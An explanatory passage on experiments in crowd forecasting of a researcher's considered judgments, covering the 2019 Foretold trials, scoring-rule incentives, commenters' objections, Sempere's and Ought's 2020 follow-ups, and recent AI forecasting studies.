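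A commenter raised the related worry that Van Nostrand and many of the forecasters might share biases, such as a readiness to disagree with conventional wisdom on certain topics, because they came from overlapping circles. Forecasters could then predict her mistakes simply by making the same ones. The commenter guessed that this explained only a small part of the result, but there is no way to check from the trial, since every forecast was scored against her judgment. A member of the team replied that the trial was meant to support a process of deliberation that might get closer to the truth than most other methods, not to establish the truth itself.

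A flaw in the scoring probably worked against the forecasters. The team had asked them to predict Van Nostrand's whole distribution, but calculated their value by scoring them against its mean alone. A forecaster who ignored her uncertainty and put all their probability near the mean would have done the assigned task badly but looked more valuable. If her distribution had peaks at 25% and 75%, for example, the mean would fall between them, where a perfect forecast of her distribution has little probability. The commenter who pointed this out thought the team was being too harsh on itself. Gooen replied that, for cost-effectiveness, her distribution should count as her own estimate of a correct value, so the fair comparison is how well she and the forecasters each estimated that value. Gooen admitted that the distinction had been confusing and was still unsure how best to set up such trials.

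Van Nostrand judged eight of the ten claims, so the forecasters could also expect most of their work to count. They might put in less effort if she were going to judge only one claim in a hundred, even for a proportionally larger reward. The experiment still shows that they could predict her judgments when they tried, but we can't assume they would be as accurate on the long lists of claims for which Gooen designed the scheme.

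### Trusting the evaluator

All of these scores use Van Nostrand's judgment as the correct answer. Her rechecks showed that she was consistent, which matters because forecasters can't predict someone whose answers keep changing. But for six of the eight claims she had only reread her notes, so she could only have caught carelessness in turning her beliefs into numbers. If her sources were misleading, rereading her notes on them would give the same wrong answer.

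Even the three-hour checks on the other two claims could have missed a fault in her approach. She had lost confidence in Harper's book on Rome partly because she changed the questions she asked, and spending more hours on her original questions might not have lowered her confidence.

*[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* acknowledges that the results mean little to someone who doesn't trust Van Nostrand. It describes this problem as partly inescapable but discusses several ways to reduce it. A trial could use more than one evaluator, or score evaluators on how well they predict what they will say after more research. It could also ask forecasters what they believe as well as what they expect the evaluator to say. A forecaster who predicts the evaluator accurately but disagrees with her may know something she doesn't, and could get more weight in the final verdict on the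 claim.

The team also wanted to give Van Nostrand a "distribution buddy", who would interview her and work out which curve best matched her beliefs, so she could concentrate on the research. Fuller write-ups or a fixed set of criteria would let outsiders check more of her reasoning. The team was wary of relying too heavily on fixed criteria, since it used a human judge to get judgments that are hard to reduce to rules.

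## Proposed uses, objections and later attempts

The team behind the 2019 trials wanted to take work off people whose judgment is scarce, such as grantmakers and reviewers. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* compares receiving 100 forecasts with receiving 20 documents. Someone has to read the documents and work out how to combine them, but a program can average the forecasts, score them and divide the credit among hundreds of people. An organiser can also admit people without credentials, because the scores identify the good forecasters. The team thought forecasters would be useful even if they did only a tenth as well as the expert, provided they cost a hundredth as much. They could make a first pass through hundreds of claims, deal with the easy ones and flag the rest for a senior researcher. In the main trial, however, the forecasters cost more than Van Nostrand.

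The team also thought that forecasting could help junior researchers prove themselves. Junior researchers in effective altruism mostly did this by writing blog posts, getting to know senior people and doing work trials for particular organisations, all of which favour people who already have connections. Someone who repeatedly predicts a senior researcher's conclusions has a record that anyone can check. Student groups could practise by forecasting the conclusions of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, or the numbers in the cost-effectiveness models of GiveWell, which evaluates charities.

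A commenter doubted that this skill would carry over to new subjects. A junior researcher might learn to predict a senior researcher's views in one field, then fail in another where the senior researcher relies on different knowledge and reasoning. A respondent replied that people usually know where their understanding of someone ends. You may be able to predict a friend's views on anthropology but know that you can't predict their views on British politics, so you would give a vague forecast there. The commenter pointed out that this only prevents overconfidence, and that a vague forecast can be honest but not very useful. The respondent agreed. The main trial couldn't test whether the skill carries over, because all its claims came from one book.

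Such a test also gives a junior researcher no credit for seeing that the senior one is wrong. The team's idea of also asking forecasters for their own opinions would help, but someone would still have to decide which disagreements to take seriously. Another comment noted that people who understand your view and still reject it may just be attached to a belief.

The third main use was forecasting vague questions. Tournament questions tend to have answers everyone can agree on, such as what score the best AI system will get on a certain benchmark. People may care more about how close AI is to general human ability, which has no agreed measure. The team proposed naming one or more trusted judges and forecasting their verdict, and some of its members had already set up an AI Forecasting Resolution Council to give such verdicts. This doesn't remove the vagueness, because forecasters still have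 to guess how the judges will read the question, as they did with the one about disease in Roman cities.

The team also ran the trials to gather evidence relevant to Christiano's amplification scheme, gain experience of how people forecast with whole distributions, and perhaps find something unexpected. Another aim was to try out a new institution for group research. Hanson had argued that many promising designs for better institutions already existed but lacked people willing to test them in real organisations.

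### Why not just hire researchers?

A commenter on the first post asked what the method adds to ordinary employment. Someone with 100 questions could hire ten people, give them ten questions each and pay them based on how valuable their work looks. Judging research is usually much easier than doing it. The employer can reward a clear explanation, or good work on a question that the employer never researches in depth. They can also reward an employee for pointing out the employer's bias, whereas a forecaster who notices the bias earns money only by predicting it. The employer could also save time by grading a random sample of the work, so random selection isn't unique to forecasting.

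The commenter also doubted that there would be many questions on which forecasters had evidence that other forecasters lacked but the judge would find, the only kind the scheme rewards properly. Evidence that is easy to find gives them no edge over the others, and if it is hard to find or explain, they will worry that the judge won't come across it. Gooen agreed that questions need to be hard enough for outside help to be useful but open enough for outsiders to answer.

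In reply, Gooen said forecasters can see the running average, learn from each other and compete. A uniform process also produces accuracy statistics that organisers can use to improve the process. Gooen expected online forecasting to be relatively expensive in the short term. Another reply emphasised scale and the method's value as a game in which young researchers could build skills and a reputation. A different commenter thought hiring scales badly because a large staff needs managers and performance reviews.

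The team didn't pay anyone to research the claims in the ordinary way, so the trial can't settle the argument, but its costs support the commenter's side. The team could have hired a second researcher as good as Van Nostrand, at her rate, for less than it spent on forecasters. Forecasting makes more sense if no such researcher is available but good forecasters are. One commenter questioned whether good forecasters would be available in that case, because replacing one generalist researcher with a group of them doesn't obviously relieve a shortage. The crowdworkers were easy to find, but their forecasts in the trial were no use.

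### Questions that are easy to outsource

The team worried that the questions easiest to hand to a crowd might be the ones that matter least. Its example was a venture capitalist who asks a crowd to predict which startups she will fund. The crowd always answers "no investment" and is right 99 times out of 100, but the one company it missed would have earned more than the rest of her portfolio.

Scoring the forecasts might not reveal the problem. If the crowd gives each of the 100 startups a 1% chance, its average log score (in base 2) is −0.08, which is close to the perfect score of 0, but the forecasts don't help the investor find the right company. If another crowd gives five startups, including the right one, a 20% chance each and the rest no chance, its average score is −0.04. That is only slightly better, but she now has five companies to examine instead of 100. The 2019 trial weighted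 claims by importance, but an investor can't give the right startup extra weight without already knowing which one it is.

Lawrence Phillips, another commenter, asked which questions a crowd can answer, and suspected a connection with the problems in computer science that many processors can work on at once. One reply suggested that a question is easier to outsource if it splits into independent parts, and harder if it needs specialist knowledge, depends on intuitions that are difficult to explain, or takes a lot of discussion to establish what the asker wants. Gooen thought it might be better to divide the work by skill than by question, since some people are good at building models and others at correcting forecasts for common biases.

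Important research questions are often hard to forecast. Some are too confused for a probability to have a clear meaning, and others ask for new ideas. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* quotes a similar complaint about crowd forecasting from the forecaster Eli Lifland, who says AI safety most needs "deep research into specific topics rather than shallow guesses". A crowd could still save a researcher time on routine claims, provided that the time saved is worth more than the cost of asking.

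Writing the questions is a large part of that cost. Strangers need the questions spelled out in full because they lack the shared understanding of a small team that forecasts its own. Gooen warned that it is easy to spend a lot of money predicting things that don't matter. *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm* describes an attempt to "amplify this research via forecasting", in which the first step was to pay a consultancy, Sage, to turn the main points of disagreement into questions.

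Language models have since automated some of this work. One system wrote 1,499 questions about real-world events and settled them several months later. Its developers estimate that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous, and that the system settled about 95% correctly. But the 2019 team wanted a human judge for questions that are hard to make unambiguous.

### Sempere's experiment with his own projects

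In 2020 Sempere used Foretold to help choose his own work. He listed 20 small altruistic projects, and ten forecasters predicted how many upvotes each would have a month after he posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum or LessWrong. They made 135 predictions, and bots that Sempere had set up made another 111. He then carried out eight of the projects, choosing them to learn whether their value was predictable, and published five:

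| Published project | Upvotes after a month |
|---|---|
| Further thoughts on Shapley values, a way of dividing credit | 31 |
| How long past technological projects took | 49 |
| Accountability in international supply chains | 22 |
| The influence of literature | 20 |
| Review of two books on designing surveys | 27 |

The forecasters had some success telling the more popular projects from the less popular ones, but were generally too optimistic. There were only five results, so this is weak evidence. The project on technology led to two posts, the first with 20 upvotes and the second with 49. Sempere counted the second. If he had counted the first, all five projects would have received between 20 and 31 upvotes, leaving little difference to predict. He had also posted the supply-chain piece on April Fools' Day, among joke proposals for new causes, and readers didn't take it very seriously.

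Each bot represented a different way of looking at the projects. The one Sempere called the "Bent Cynic", which he associated with being depressed, scored better than the other bots and all ten people. He suspected that it did well because its forecasts weren't swayed by polite fictions. A commenter offered a simpler explanation. People mostly read popular posts, so they overestimate how many upvotes a typical post gets, and a pessimist will do better than them without any special insight into the projects. Some of the other bots also pulled the average up, and there were so many bots that a single human forecast could barely move it.

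Upvotes are easy to count but a poor substitute for a judge's rating. Sempere rated the value of 25 randomly chosen forum posts, and upvotes accounted for about 27% of the variation in his ratings. He decided it would have been better to have several judges grade each project against a set of criteria.

One participant made high forecasts for the projects they wanted Sempere to carry out. Participants in the 2019 trials had little reason to do this, because a random draw decided which claims Van Nostrand would judge. When forecasts affect a decision, people who care about the decision may give up a small prize to influence it. Sempere also read the comments and considered possible harms before choosing, which limited the damage. He found many of the comments valuable, and about $100 of the $259 he paid out went to their writers.

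### Paying forecasters to help each other

Sempere's scoring rule addressed the problem from 2019 that sharing evidence cost forecasters money. It started from a prior made by his bots and paid

reward = ½ × (own improvement on the prior) + ½ × (the other forecasters' improvement on the prior).

In the earlier example, the others stand at 50% and one forecaster has evidence that justifies 80%. The calculation here assumes that the prior is also 50%. If the forecaster keeps the evidence private, they improve on the prior by 0.28 points on average and the others don't improve at all, so the reward is 0.14. If the forecaster shares it and the others move to 75%, the others improve by 0.27 and the reward rises to 0.27. Under the 2019 rule, sharing cut the expected reward from 0.28 to 0.01.

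The new rule also has weaknesses. A forecaster who contributes nothing and repeats the prior still earns 0.13 from the others' improvement. Copying the others' forecast earns about 0.27, as much as finding the evidence and sharing it, whereas in 2019 copying the average earned no bonus. The rule therefore gives people more reason to share what they know than to look for evidence. Sempere regarded it as roughly proper and thought it solved the known incentive problems of forecasting tournaments. He later realised he should have added a constant to prevent negative payments.

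### Predicting researchers' forecasts

In two other attempts in 2020, people again tried to predict one person's considered opinion. In Metaculus' *Amplified forecasting* (2020), 23 people predicted an estimate by Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on amplification. Shlegeris was to make an informed estimate of how much computing power the largest machine-learning training run before 2030 would use. Forecasting ran from 30 June to 8 July, and his answer was due on 26 July. The crowd's median was 12.3 on the question's scale, with half of its probability between 9.0 and 16.4. Metaculus resolved the question as "ambiguous", so these forecasts could not be scored.

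That July, Ought's *Competition* came closer to the 2019 design and cited the work on epistemic spot checks as similar in spirit. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, spent 30 minutes forecasting when most top researchers working towards artificial general intelligence would agree with certain safety concerns. Entrants posted arguments and predicted what his forecast would be after he had read everything and spent another two to five hours on it. They drew their predictions as curves in Elicit, a tool Ought (2020) hoped to use to gradually automate forecasters' reasoning.

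One $200 prize went to the most accurate prediction. Ought awarded a second $200 prize to a comment drawn at random, with better odds for comments that had changed Shah's mind more. The second prize rewarded people for sharing evidence, but it also paid them to change the opinion they were predicting.

Shah changed his forecast only slightly. He raised the chance that most of these researchers already agreed from 0.1% to 3%, and the chance that they would agree only after 2100 or never from 35% to 40%. Ethan Perez won the accuracy prize by adjusting Shah's first forecast. For example, he quadrupled the probability for 2020 to 2022 and cut the probability after 2040 by a tenth, guided by the number of comments on each side and their upvotes. As with the fact-checking data that Evans and colleagues collected, others could add little to the quick answer.

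Entrants in the contest also had to predict how Shah would interpret the question. He said he wouldn't clarify it until the contest was over, and told them to assume what they thought he would assume. Jacob Pfau, who won the prize for comments, gave a 75% chance that Shah would take a broad view of which research counted, and Shah did. Another entrant pointed out that "building" superintelligent AI could mean anything from working on basic theory to finishing the last phase of training. Almost no researcher would agree to stop work on basic theory until all safety problems were solved, but most might agree to hold off on finishing training, which is how Shah meant "building".

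One entrant admitted to aiming roughly for first place instead of accuracy, as critics of winner-takes-all contests would expect. Another noticed an advantage in submitting late, after reading everyone else's arguments, and placing a forecast right beside a rival's. Ought imagined that in real use Shah would fully research one question in ten and adopt the crowd's prediction for the other nine after skimming the arguments. The contest couldn't show whether this would work, because it had only one question and Shah was certain to research it.

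### How much the judge needs to know

Gooen later considered how to reduce the work required of judges. *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* argues that a judge need not find evidence that the forecasters missed. Suppose the forecasters have published everything they know and forecast 60%, and that they are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 60% likely happen 60% of the time. A judge who reads only their evidence should also arrive at 60%. A judge who does more research might arrive at 80% or 40%, but the forecasters should expect the judge's answer to average 60%, or their forecast was wrong. More research therefore makes their rewards riskier without changing what they should predict. On this view, the judge mainly has to check that the forecasters are calibrated and that the method of combining their forecasts works.

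This would take much less time than the 45 minutes Van Nostrand spent on each claim, but it loses some of the benefit of her research. A judge who read only the forecasters' evidence on Roman ships, for example, would have repeated their mistake. Gooen accepted that organisers can't take calibration for granted. To check calibration, a judge has to look beyond the forecasters' evidence at least some of the time.

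Gooen continued this line of work at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. Its 2023 post *Relative Value Functions*, which proposes a format for estimating value, links to the first of the 2019 posts. Sempere asked a forecaster for quick estimates of about 150 project ideas, which took about five hours. A comment in the same discussion linked such work to Gooen's 2018 scheme and suggested expanding it in stages. People would first evaluate some examples by hand, volunteers and inexpensive forecasters would add more, and machine learning would eventually extend the estimates to many more documents.

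### AI systems as the forecasters

In the 2018 post, Gooen also expected AI to take over the predicting. AI systems have since become much better at forecasting public events. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which covers results up to May of that year, ranks bots above the public, close to the combined forecast of Metaculus users, and below professional forecasters. Bots could cover long lists of claims without the growing prize fund that people would need. But the outcomes of public events don't depend on how one particular person weighs the evidence, so these results may not carry over to predicting an evaluator's judgments.

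*RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eleven language models could predict, before writing an answer, if another AI would grade it "great", "ok" or "bad". This was meant to let a small, cheap model pass on questions it would answer badly. Without help, the smaller models typically did no better than guessing. They improved a lot when the researchers gave them a "report card" listing the grade they had most often received on each of five sets of questions, such as competition mathematics and medical diagnosis. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the judge's grades) also helped.

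Given a report card, a model can recognise a mathematics question and predict its usual mathematics grade without anticipating any of the judge's reasoning. To predict Van Nostrand's answers, it would have to work out what she would find in 45 minutes, how much that would persuade her and how unsure she would remain. The AI judge also had reference answers where the datasets included them, and could provide training examples by grading thousands of responses, far more than a human researcher produces. Rerunning the 2019 trial with current models would not be a reliable test, because Van Nostrand's answers have been public for years and the models may have seen them in training.
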